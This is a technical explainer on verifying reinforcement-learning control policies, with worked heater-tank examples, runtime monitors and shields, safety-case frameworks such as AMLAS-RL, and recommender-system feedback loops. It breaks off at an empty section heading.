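The heater treats any output below 0 as off. This policy heats at full power up to 55 °C, at half power at 60 °C, and not at all from 65 °C upwards. Interval bound propagation checks the property by passing the whole range of readings through the network at once. It finds the lowest and highest value of each neuron, then assumes the worst combination of those values.

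| Readings | h₁ | h₂ | Lowest possible output | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 to 71 | 14 to 16 | 3 to 5 | 100 − 160 + 27 = −33 | 100 − 140 + 45 = 5 |
| 69 to 70 | 14 to 15 | 3 to 4 | 100 − 150 + 27 = −23 | 100 − 140 + 36 = −4 |
| 70 to 71 | 15 to 16 | 4 to 5 | 100 − 160 + 36 = −24 | 100 − 150 + 45 = −5 |

The calculation for the full range is inconclusive because it allows an output of 5, which would turn the heater on. That output is impossible, since it combines the value of h₁ at 69 °C with the value of h₂ at 71 °C. Splitting the range in two reduces the error enough to finish the proof. The output stays below 0 in both halves, so the heater is off for every reading from 69 to 71 °C.

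Other verifiers search for an input that breaks the property. If the engineer had required the heater to be off at 64 °C and above, such a search could return 64 °C as a counterexample, because the output there is 10 percent. Marzari and colleagues recommend this kind of tool for debugging, because it gives the engineer a specific failure to examine.

### Why larger networks are hard to verify

Once we know which neurons are at zero, the network reduces to a simple linear formula, but the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially. Two neurons have at most 4 combinations, while 128 neurons can have up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Splitting the inputs leads to a similar problem. For a policy with 20 sensor readings, halving the range of each one creates about a million boxes to check. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that the time every known algorithm needs grows explosively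 in the worst cases.

Practical tools reduce the work by tracking how the neurons relate. Above 66 °C, the tank policy's output is exactly 56 − T, so it lies between −15 and −13 for the readings in question, and no splitting is needed. Tools such as α,β-CROWN calculate linear bounds of this kind and split only where the bounds are too loose. In the benchmarks Marzari and colleagues compare, such tools scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

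Finding every input that leads to a forbidden action is even harder, but it would show engineers where to retrain or restrict the policy. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds and found about 90 percent of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06 percent. Engineers can use that result to locate faults, but they can't conclude that all other inputs are safe, because the method missed about 10 percent of the unsafe region.

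### From one decision to a whole run

The proof that the heater is off at 69 °C and above does not guarantee that the water stays below 70 °C. If the heating element stores enough heat to warm the water by 2 degrees after the power goes off, water at 69 °C will reach 71 °C. Proving that the water stays below 70 °C therefore also requires a model of the tank.

In the simpler tank without stored heat, the temperature changes by (power − 50)/50 degrees each minute. Let the error e be the temperature minus 60 °C. Between 55 and 65 °C, the two-neuron policy changes the temperature by −0.2e each minute, so the next error is 0.8e.

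A reachable set contains every state that the system could be in at a given time. If the water starts anywhere from 57 to 62 °C, it will be between 57.6 and 61.6 °C after one minute and between 59.7 and 60.2 °C after ten. If no reachable set up to a given time contains an unsafe temperature, the run is safe up to that time.

For complicated systems, engineers usually have to calculate a larger set that certainly contains the true one, and the excess can build up. Suppose the calculation treats the temperature and the heater's response as independent intervals. After one minute it gives 56.6 to 62.6 °C, which is wider than the starting range although the true range has shrunk. After ten minutes the upper bound reaches almost 71 °C, so the proof fails even though the policy is safe. Enclosing a curved set in a simple shape causes similar growth, known as the wrapping effect. *Context-dependent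 Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effect with Taylor models, which describe each set by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error.

A Lyapunov function removes the need to calculate a new set for every minute. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the tank, V = e² works, because the next value is (0.8e)² = 0.64e². Since V keeps falling towards zero, water that starts between 55 and 65 °C approaches 60 °C and never leaves that range. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to bring the system back to its target.

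Approaching the target does not guarantee safety on the way. A robot can return to its path through a series of swings and hit something during one of them. Barrier functions deal with safety directly. A barrier function h is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In the version for systems that act at fixed intervals, described by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, each action must satisfy

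h(next state) ≥ ρ × h(current state)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If h starts positive, it can shrink but never become negative. For the simple tank, let h = 70 − T and ρ = 0.5. At 69.5 °C, h is 0.5 and must be at least 0.25 a minute later. The water may therefore warm by at most 0.25 degrees, which limits the heater to 62.5 percent. At 70 °C the limit is half power. This condition does not require the water ever to reach 60 °C.

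If the heating element stored heat, 70 − T would no longer work as a barrier, because the water could keep warming after the heater was switched off. The barrier would have to subtract the warming still to come, so engineers would need to know how hot the element was. For a robot or a car, finding a valid function is much harder. Engineers can train a neural network to act as one, but as Marzari and colleagues observe, this shifts the burden of verification to that network.

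### What current tools can handle

One-step verification of ordinary feedforward networks is the most mature area. In Marzari and colleagues' benchmarks, the policies choose from a short list of actions, and the properties concern whether sensor noise can change the choice. Several tools can check such properties without a model of the environment.

Whole-run verification is less developed and has no standard benchmarks. The calculated sets of reachable states tend to grow with the length of the run, and most methods assume that the environment's behaviour is known or closely approximated. Rare failures over long runs are especially hard to handle, because worst-case methods either miss them or overestimate the danger so much that the result is useless.

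Policies with memory are also hard to verify. A recurrent network may respond differently to the same input depending on what came before, so a proof has to cover its internal memory as well as its inputs. Existing methods often include memory states that no real sequence of events could produce, which leads to false alarms. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also violate the assumption that the network consists of linear pieces. In both cases, a developer who wants a proof may have to choose a simpler policy than the one that performs best.

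### Building a policy until it passes

Engineers can make verification part of training instead of verifying a finished policy. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) alternates between improving a policy and searching for simulated scenarios in which it fails. Each scenario fixes the starting state and all later disturbances, so the program can replay any failure exactly.

The improvement stage uses an evolutionary strategy. It makes many slightly altered copies of the network, runs them in the simulator, and moves the network's parameters towards those of the copies that did better. The program then draws new random scenarios to check that the policy breaks no safety rule and earns at least a stated minimum reward. It adds any scenarios where the policy fails to the set for the next round, which concentrates on the worst ones. The process ends when a check finds no failures or the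 computing budget runs out.

A policy that passes has a statistical guarantee that, with 99 percent confidence, it fails in at most 1 percent of scenarios. Curcio and colleagues call such policies "formally verified", but the guarantee comes from well over 1,000 successful simulations, so it is closer to testing than to the proofs above. They also write that their simulated humanoid never falls, which is a stronger claim than the guarantee supports. If each scenario were a day of the tank's operation, the guarantee would allow scalding on three or four days a year.

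The check still distinguishes policies with similar average rewards. Curcio and colleagues applied its safety part to 25 published policies for four simulated robots, and only 6 passed. Their own policies passed for all four robots. Their certified minimum reward for the humanoid was 12,240, above the best average they cite for other methods, 11,888. For a four-legged robot, it was 6,505, well below the best cited average of 10,133. They also produced certified policies after adding small random errors to the sensors and motors.

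Training requires considerable computation. The humanoid took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to an estimated 10,900 hours on one, while comparable methods took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor. All the results come from simulation, so the certificate holds for a real robot only as far as the simulated scenarios match the conditions the robot will meet.

### Enforcing limits while the policy runs

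The Simplex architecture combines a learned controller, a trusted fallback controller and a monitor that chooses between them. Chemical plants apply the same principle with separate safety systems, and Waymo's cars with an onboard validation layer. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write the monitor's rule in this form:

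- use the policy's action if the predicted next state is in the safe set
- otherwise, use the fallback's action.

The safe set has to be smaller than the set of states that break no limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every limit, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe starting from it. For the tank with stored heat, 70 °C is admissible, but when the element is hot, only temperatures up to 68 °C are recoverable. If the monitor checks once a minute and the water can warm by 1 degree between checks, it has to switch to the fallback at 67 °C.

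According to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield assigns a set of allowed actions to each state and changes the policy's choice only if it is outside that set. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, while others replace an unsafe choice afterwards. When actions are continuous, a safety filter can find the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies a barrier condition.

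If a policy for the simple tank, without stored heat, selects full power at 69.5 °C, the water would reach 70.5 °C. All three mechanisms would therefore intervene, but in different ways.

| Mechanism | Power it applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, with a fallback that turns the heater off | 0% | The fallback takes over completely |
| Shield, with a choice of off, half or full power | 0% or 50% | Either action is allowed, and the policy's preference can decide |
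| Barrier filter with ρ = 0.5 | 62.5% | This is the smallest change that satisfies the condition |

Jäger and colleagues tested Simplex on a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The fallback was pure pursuit, a simple method of steering towards a point further along the path. They ran the fallback from about 1.2 million combinations of position and angle to find which ones it could recover from. On a track with sharp corners, a deliberately undertrained policy strayed by up to 2.75 metres on its own and 0.94 metres with Simplex. Even the fully trained policy strayed by up to 1.38 metres on its own and needed Simplex to stay within the limit.

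With the monitor, however, the fully trained policy's average speed on that track fell from 0.73 to 0.49 metres per second, about the speed of the fallback alone. The monitor used a conservative estimate of where the fallback could recover, so it often took control away from the policy. An operator who adopts a learned policy for its performance may therefore lose most of the benefit.

### How training with a shield changes the policy

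A monitor that blocks unsafe actions can also make training safer, but the policy may learn to depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using several kinds of monitor, and tested them with and without the monitor.

In one set of two-dimensional docking experiments, agents trained with a Simplex monitor succeeded in 92 percent of tests with the monitor on and 34 percent with it off. Penalizing the agents whenever the monitor intervened changed those rates to 73 and 46 percent. In the three-dimensional version, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with or without the monitor, and the pendulum agents never became dependent on the monitor. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random numbers, so engineers have to test each trained policy for dependence.

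Yang and colleagues separated the effect of the filter from the effect of a safety penalty. They trained policies to steer around obstacles and tested each in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

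With the filter off, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. A likely reason is that it never experienced the collisions its own choices would have caused. The penalty taught the policy to avoid unsafe choices, and adding the filter during training made little difference once the filter was off. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. In that case, the policy trained with both succeeded 91.7 percent of the time with the filter off, compared with 87.6 percent for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

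Dependence on the filter matters less if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training and running a policy with the same perfect filter need not reduce its long-run performance. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so every action the policy can choose has a safe effect, and ordinary reinforcement learning can look for the best result. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. A more cautious filter, like the monitor on the delivery robot, can still reduce performance.

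The theorem is compatible with the experiments because it applies to the policy and filter together, and the poor results came from removing the filter. The release candidate therefore has to include both. If engineers later change the filter's limits or switch it off, the earlier test results no longer apply. Recording how often the filter intervenes would also reveal whether the policy itself has become much worse.

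### When the model, the sensors or the fallback are wrong

Proofs and monitors both depend on a description of the plant. Jäger and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, again with a robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They proved where the fallback controllers could recover if the robot followed simplified equations of motion. To test whether the monitor would react in time, they used a fallback controller in place of a learned one and reversed its steering partway through each run.

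In 4,000 simulations based on the same equations, the robot never strayed by more than 0.98 metres. The monitor needed to predict only one control period, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. In a simulator that included wheel slip and sensor noise, the same setting allowed deviations of over 3 metres. On the real robot, the largest deviation was 11.4 metres.

With predictions 0.5 seconds ahead, the real robot stayed within the limit in most tests but broke it three times. With 0.75 seconds, the fallback intervened 70 times without a violation, and the robot stayed within 0.7 metres. The researchers found these settings by experiment, so the evidence for the final margin came from testing. If the 70 interventions were independent, they would rule out a violation rate above about 4 percent per intervention at 95 percent confidence.

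A monitor can also fail because its measurements are inaccurate. If the tank's thermometer reads 5 degrees low, a monitor set to act at 67 °C will not act until the tank reaches 72 °C. A second thermometer would help only if the same fault did not affect both. The robot's monitor had to estimate how sharply the path ahead curved. Using many points along the path smoothed out noise but could hide a sharp bend, while using few points caused false alarms.

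The fallback must keep the system safe starting from the state in which it takes over. In the robot tests with a half-second prediction, the violations happened when the monitor switched directly to a faster fallback that could recover from fewer positions. The monitor must also finish its calculations before the next action is due. The robot's monitor took at most 4.1 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period, but filters that solve a difficult optimization problem at every step may not finish in time.

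### When switching itself oscillates

A monitor can introduce a new kind of action oscillation. Suppose it turns the tank's heater off at 67 °C and returns control to the policy as soon as the water cools below that. If the policy always heats near that temperature, it warms the water back to 67 °C and the monitor intervenes again, perhaps every few seconds. Barrier filters can switch on and off in the same way near a limit, which wears out equipment.

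Hysteresis uses different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. If the monitor turns the heater off at 67 °C and waits until 64 °C to return control, a tank that warms and cools by 1 degree a minute will switch only once every three minutes. Jäger and colleagues (2026) return control when a Lyapunov function shows that the robot is close enough to its path. They tried three thresholds and found no consistent difference, probably because the fallback could recover from well outside the area where control switched.

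A minimum dwell time instead requires the system to keep a controller for a set period. This can prevent a more serious problem, in which switching makes a system unstable even though each controller is stable by itself. Suppose that, after a switch, the error can be as large as κρᵗ times its starting size, where t is the number of steps, κ is greater than 1 and ρ is less than 1. The error may grow at first before it shrinks. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) keeps the system's state bounded with a dwell time τ that satisfies

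τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

For κ = 4 and ρ = 0.8, this requires at least 7 steps between switches. After 7 steps the error is at most 4 × 0.8⁷ = 0.84 times its starting size, so it shrinks. With a switch every 3 steps, the factor is 4 × 0.8³ = 2.05, so the error could double from one switch to the next. Making switches less likely would not be enough, because several could still happen close together by chance.

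The formula assumes that every controller is stable by itself, which engineers usually cannot show for a learned policy. Simplex systems therefore apply the dwell time only to the fallback. In the 2025 experiments, Jäger and colleagues set it to 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time they saw in simulation. This setting contributed to the robot's lower speed. They did not impose a minimum time on the learned policy, because the monitor must be able to take control from it immediately.

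## The view that a structured safety case must carry the decision

The delivery robot in the last experiments had a proof, 4,000 successful simulations and a trusted fallback, and it still ended up 11.4 metres off its path. Each kind of evidence depends on its own conditions, such as an accurate model or working sensors. Somebody has to check that these conditions all hold at the same time and that the evidence covers every hazard. Supporters of safety cases want that reasoning written down before release, in a form that others can challenge.

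*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The arguments follow a pattern that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in the 1950s. A claim rests on data, and a warrant explains why the data support the claim. For the tank, the claim might be that the policy will not scald anyone in homes where the inflow is between 5 and 20 °C. The data might be 2,995 simulated days without overheating, and the warrant would be that those days resemble days in real homes. A reviewer who knows that the simulator leaves out limescale can challenge the warrant without disputing the test results.

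Engineers usually organize the argument by hazard, which makes gaps easier to see. If the tank's safety case contains a proof, a cut-out switch and thousands of tests for scalding but nothing for Legionella, a reviewer will notice the gap.

### An argument for a system that keeps learning

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed an early outline for such a case. They were thinking of systems that go on learning in use. A conventional safety case relies on predictions that designers make about the system's behaviour, and a system that learns can make those predictions out of date. Their top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", and four claims support it:

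- The system's present configuration is safe.
- When the system changes its behaviour in response to rewards or costs, the change introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
- If no safe change is possible, the system can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- The system is safe in that state.

The outline can include each kind of evidence described in the earlier sections. For a tank policy that retrains itself every night, tests would support the claim about the present configuration, safe learning steps would support the claim about changes, and a fallback controller would support the other two claims. If the policy is frozen, the claim about changes matters only when the operator installs a new version.

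Bragg and Habli left all four claims without evidence, and much of their paper explains why evidence will be hard to get. The system needs warning signs that it is approaching danger, because counts of past accidents come too late. Strict limits on learning may keep it from discovering the safest behaviour. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable. Bragg and Habli do not settle whether a learning system should update its own safety case, an idea they call "highly contentious".

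### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, sets out what evidence engineers should collect while they build a machine learning component. Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument, which the engineers complete with this evidence. AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on a stop-sign detector.

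Paterson and colleagues list reinforcement learning as future work, although another team had already applied AMLAS to the "AI Clinician", a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were a significant challenge because intensive care and sepsis are complex and highly uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work closely together to define unsafe treatment. Imrie and colleagues then adapted the whole method into AMLAS-RL.

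| Stage | Main outputs | What changes from supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements that engineers can train and test against | They concern sequences of actions, so they overlap with requirements for the whole system |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and plans for training, internal testing and verification | The three plans replace fixed sets of data |
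| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The log must record the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and a log | Tests must look beyond the reward for unsafe behaviour |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log must cover sequences of states |

Stage 3 changes most because a policy produces its own data as it acts, whereas developers of a stop-sign detector can collect photographs in advance. Imrie and colleagues therefore apply the four AMLAS criteria for data to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating domain (completeness) and produce sensor readings that match those of the deployed system (relevance). Training must explore widely and return to states where the policy needs more practice (balance). A tank simulator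 that leaves out power cuts would fail on completeness, however many days it simulated.

An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the policy. According to Paterson and colleagues, this is meant to prevent data leakage, in which information about the final test influences the model. They also want the testers to adopt "an adversarial mindset" and include more of the difficult cases than ordinary use would contain.

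Leaked test cases can distort results even when developers are honest. If developers knew that the testers would start a vehicle close to an obstacle, they could train the policy for exactly that and pass without improving it at anything else. Their own test results may also be too favourable if they choose the best-scoring of several policies. Test cases stay secret for only one round, because once the testers report a failure and the developers correct it, the testers need new ones.

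### The delivery vehicle that went back for redesign

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the stages on their simulated delivery vehicle, which has enough energy for 250 time steps. They require the vehicle to reach its goal with energy remaining in at least 60 percent of missions and to collide with the obstacle in no more than 10 percent. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

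The developers tested the trained policy on 1,000 random missions. The verification team then ran 500 random missions and another 250 that began between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to estimate the probabilities in a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour, which it then analysed with a model-checking program.

| Evidence | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
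|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle met its requirements in general but not when it started near the obstacle. The hidden tests had found this weakness, which the developers' own tests missed. Imrie and colleagues sent the design back to stage 3, where the teams would reconsider all three plans.

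A closer look at the numbers suggests that the policy should have gone back sooner. With 602 successes in 1,000 missions, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the success rate is

0.602 − 1.645 × √(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,000) ≈ 0.577

The internal test therefore did not establish a success rate of at least 60 percent. A policy with a true success rate of 58 percent would have about an 11 percent chance of reaching the goal in at least 600 of 1,000 missions. The developers needed about 626 successes in 1,000 missions to show 60 percent. Even if the model-checking figure is treated as a success rate over 5,000 missions, its lower bound is only 59.3 percent.

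The result near the obstacle is uncertain too. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60 percent would do that badly in 250 missions about 24 percent of the time. It is also unclear whether the 60 percent requirement applies to every kind of start or only to the average mission.

The figures for unsafe zones are more informative. The average of 23.48 time steps proves that at least one mission exceeded the limit of 20. But the average of 15.94 does not show that every mission stayed within it. If half the missions spent 2 steps in unsafe zones and half spent 30, the average would be 16 even though half the missions broke the limit. The developers should have counted the missions that exceeded 20 steps.

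The paper also contains apparent slips. It defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but the properties for the model checker require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. As written, a vehicle would have to crash in most missions to pass. The reported results fit the intended properties, so the two states were probably swapped only in print. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions, and the reported 7.56 percent of 1,000 missions is 75.6 collisions, which is not a whole number. A model checker checks whatever property an engineer enters, so reviewers need to see the property as well as the result.

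### A hazard analysis, a finished case and a list of questions

Other researchers have concentrated on parts of this process. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The method treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no component breaks. Analysts divide a mission into phases and consider four ways each control action could cause harm. For example, the policy could fail to switch off the tank's heater when the water is hot, switch it off when the water is already too cold, switch it off too late, or switch it back on too soon.

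The researchers trained one policy to fly a simulated delivery drone through a forest, then tested whether it avoided a tree in 20 flights at each wind speed. It succeeded in every flight in still air and at 2.25 metres per second, in 95 percent at 4.5 and in 40 percent at 18. Their earlier presentation reported 55 percent success at 9 metres per second and called that wind heavy, but they now call it medium. They concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

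That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Nineteen successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres, and breaking that limit is the first hazard on the researchers' list. They then changed the reward to penalise breaking the limit, but the paper gives no results for the retrained policy. In a safety case, the claim that the drone keeps its distance would have appeared directly above this result, where a reviewer could see that the two conflict.

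A finished safety case can have similar problems. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) presents one for the Quanser QCar, a small research car whose learned policy drives it through a crossing without traffic lights. Other researchers had already built and trained the policy, so Sivakumar used only the AMLAS stages for scoping, requirements and deployment, and left out those for data, learning and verification.

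One requirement in the case is that the car avoid collisions at least 96 percent of the time. As support, the case cites results from four traffic scenarios in which all the cars crossed safely. If each scenario was run only once, four successes are compatible with a success rate as low as 47 percent. The case uses the same results as evidence that the requirements are valid and that the policy works once installed in the car. Several of the supports that the diagrams show for the top claim therefore depend on the same four scenarios.

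In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) replace some of the claims in a safety case with questions, because a conventional case may reinforce bias by affirming claims. Their framework, SAFE-RL, groups 17 questions that developers must answer with evidence under three goals: readiness for real conditions, risk management, and human control.

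Three specialists tried the framework on their own projects with drones and ground vehicles. One question was whether the system could detect situations unlike its training. One specialist replied, "I don't have a complete answer for this", then assumed that the drone would have some way of detecting anomalies. The published table still has a tick beside this answer, so a reader who looked only at the ticks would miss the gap that the question revealed.

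### What the frameworks ask about training

None of these frameworks sets a standard for how stable training must be.

| Framework | What it includes about training |
|---|---|
| Bragg and Habli | A claim that each change in behaviour is safe, with no evidence specified |
| AMLAS-RL | A plan for tracking progress and a log of design decisions |
| SAFE-RL | Questions about the variety of training scenarios and the handling of risk |
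| RL-STPA | Training for a fixed number of steps, with smooth control among the suggested safety measures |
| Quanser case | No evidence from the training stage |

AMLAS-RL comes closest to requiring such evidence. Developers must explain in the training plan how they will record progress and judge whether learning has converged. But AMLAS-RL doesn't limit how far performance may drop between checkpoints, and it doesn't require developers to repeat the training to see whether the result was typical. In the vehicle example, the developers planned 500 episodes and plotted the cumulative number of successful missions. A cumulative total cannot fall, so a policy that was getting worse would only make the line less steep.

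RL-STPA lists smooth control as a possible safety measure, which could reveal whether the finished policy's actions oscillate. However, the drone study mainly tracked success rate and distance from obstacles.

A safety case could easily include claims about training. For the tank, the operator could claim that the released checkpoint was chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and that nine of ten repeated training runs produced a policy that passed the same tests. The log in stage 4 of AMLAS-RL would be a natural place for this evidence, but the method lets each team decide whether to collect it.

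### Confirmation bias

The best-known objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examined their role in approving systems. Leveson summarized her objections in 2014 on a mailing list for safety engineers, in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. In her view, most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and reviewers share the authors' bias. She prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience, and argued that developers cannot choose which information to present when a regulator requires a specific process.

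*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, accept that this risk is credible, but they reject another common criticism, that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development.

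Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* treats the accident as evidence that safety cases can encourage paperwork over real safety. Hawkins points to the review's finding that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. These readings are compatible, because a good case might have saved the aircraft, but the accident also shows that an organization can produce a very bad one and rely on it.

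Hawkins's remedy is to look for objections while writing the argument. After adding each layer of claims, the writers list serious challenges and decide how to answer them. They can show that a challenge is wrong, change the system or the argument, justify their confidence in the evidence, place a requirement on operators, or monitor for the problem in use. In his insulin pump example, the listed hazards were low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps showed that the materials could also cause allergic reactions, so the writers added that hazard and a new branch of the argument.

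He distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which attacks the link between the claim and its support. For the delivery vehicle, the average of 23.48 time steps near the obstacle rebuts the claim that no mission exceeds 20. The lower bound of 57.7 percent undercuts the claim of 60 percent success, because the true rate may be high enough but the test did not show it. A team that looked only for failed tests would have missed this second problem.

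Safety engineers call such challenges defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends documenting the search for them and, for a stronger test, writing a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until each defeater is either refuted or accepted as a remaining doubt.

The search for defeaters can also be biased. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic method, the search can become superficial and depend on who does the reviewing. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, find that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently, and they propose a standard form for recording them. They tried the form in two case studies, while Hawkins used a simplified pump. These examples show that the methods can uncover gaps, but not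 how many dangerous gaps remain.

Leveson's alternative also has limits. In the same mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a large problem, it does not badly affect the engineers who assess civil aircraft. Rules based on past experience are harder to write for learned policies, which have a much shorter history than aircraft. The delivery vehicle would have met a rule that required 600 successes in 1,000 missions.

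But a required process did reveal the vehicle's weakness near the obstacle. A separate team chose the tests and kept them secret, so finding the weakness did not depend on the developers doubting their own work. AMLAS-RL therefore contains some of what Leveson asks for, alongside the argument she distrusts.

Her other objection is harder to answer. She doubts that regulators, at least in the United States, could find enough qualified people to evaluate every argument individually. Retraining would add to that work. An operator who replaced the tank's policy every month would need a new review each time, or a convincing reason why the last review still applied.

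## Recommender systems

Recommender systems change quickly. Rawat describes a Facebook policy for sending notifications that the company retrained daily. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that trains on a continuous stream of user data. Companies in this field therefore rely heavily on live experiments, in which a small share of users gets a new policy before everyone else.

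### What the policy chooses and what counts as reward

The state is a user's history of watching, liking and skipping, and the action is the next item or list of items to show. In the music experiments of Matveev and colleagues, the reward for each recommended track is a tenth of the fraction played, plus 1 if the listener likes it. Listeners liked only 1.13 percent of tracks, so almost all rewards depended only on how much of the track was played.

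Operators also want people to be glad they use the service a year from now, but a learning algorithm needs its reward sooner. YouTube's 2019 recommender counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, according to Rawat. A short-term reward like this can rise while the service gets worse. Kuaishou's engineers tried rewarding only the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. In one live test, watch time rose 3.17 percent compared with the old system, but the number of videos viewed fell 9.87 percent.

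OneRec's developers then switched to a reward from a neural network that combines clicks, likes, comments, watch time and other signals into one score for each user. This raised both watch time and the number of videos viewed, but the score still predicts engagement. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec learns to match its reward model and does not optimize long-term reward.

### How unstable updates cause harm

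One hazard is that updates to a recommender can erratically change how many users see a creator's work. Schaul and colleagues found that a single training update could change the preferred action in nearly a tenth of states without changing the score. If an update cuts a creator's audience from 1 percent of users to 0.2 percent, total watch time may not change, because users watch something else.

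OneRec had a similar problem. Without extra filtering, it showed significantly more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other material. The engineers reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share exceeded a set level. Exposure to them fell by 9.59 percent while watch time stayed stable, so monitoring watch time would not have revealed the problem.

A recommender also trains on data it helped to create. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that users give feedback only on recommended items. Adding that feedback to the training data makes what the policy learns about users less representative, and adding it to the test data makes the evaluation less reliable.

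For example, suppose a listener would choose jazz 20 percent of the time without recommendations, and a bad update makes the policy recommend 60 percent jazz. If 90 percent of listening follows the recommendations and 10 percent follows the listener's own taste, the next month's records show 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 percent jazz. A policy retrained each month to match the records recommends 56 percent jazz, then 52.4 percent, and still about 34 percent after ten rounds. If the listener played whatever was recommended, the policy would stay at 60 percent and its predictions would match the records perfectly.

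Earlier work had shown that repeated retraining settles if the model has little influence on the data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) explains what happens when the influence is strong, using the "stable signal", the part of the data that does not depend on the model. However, settling is not always good for everyone. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated periodic retraining with data from online shopping and music streaming. As people followed recommendations more often, each person's choices could become more varied while total demand often concentrated on popular items. An operator who measured only variety per user would see an improvement while less popular artists lost listeners.

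Retraining can also erase patterns that later return, such as demand for Christmas music. A high score on one snapshot of data doesn't show how well an algorithm retains old patterns or adapts to new ones. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes an offline test that profiles algorithms on both.

### Policies that change what users want

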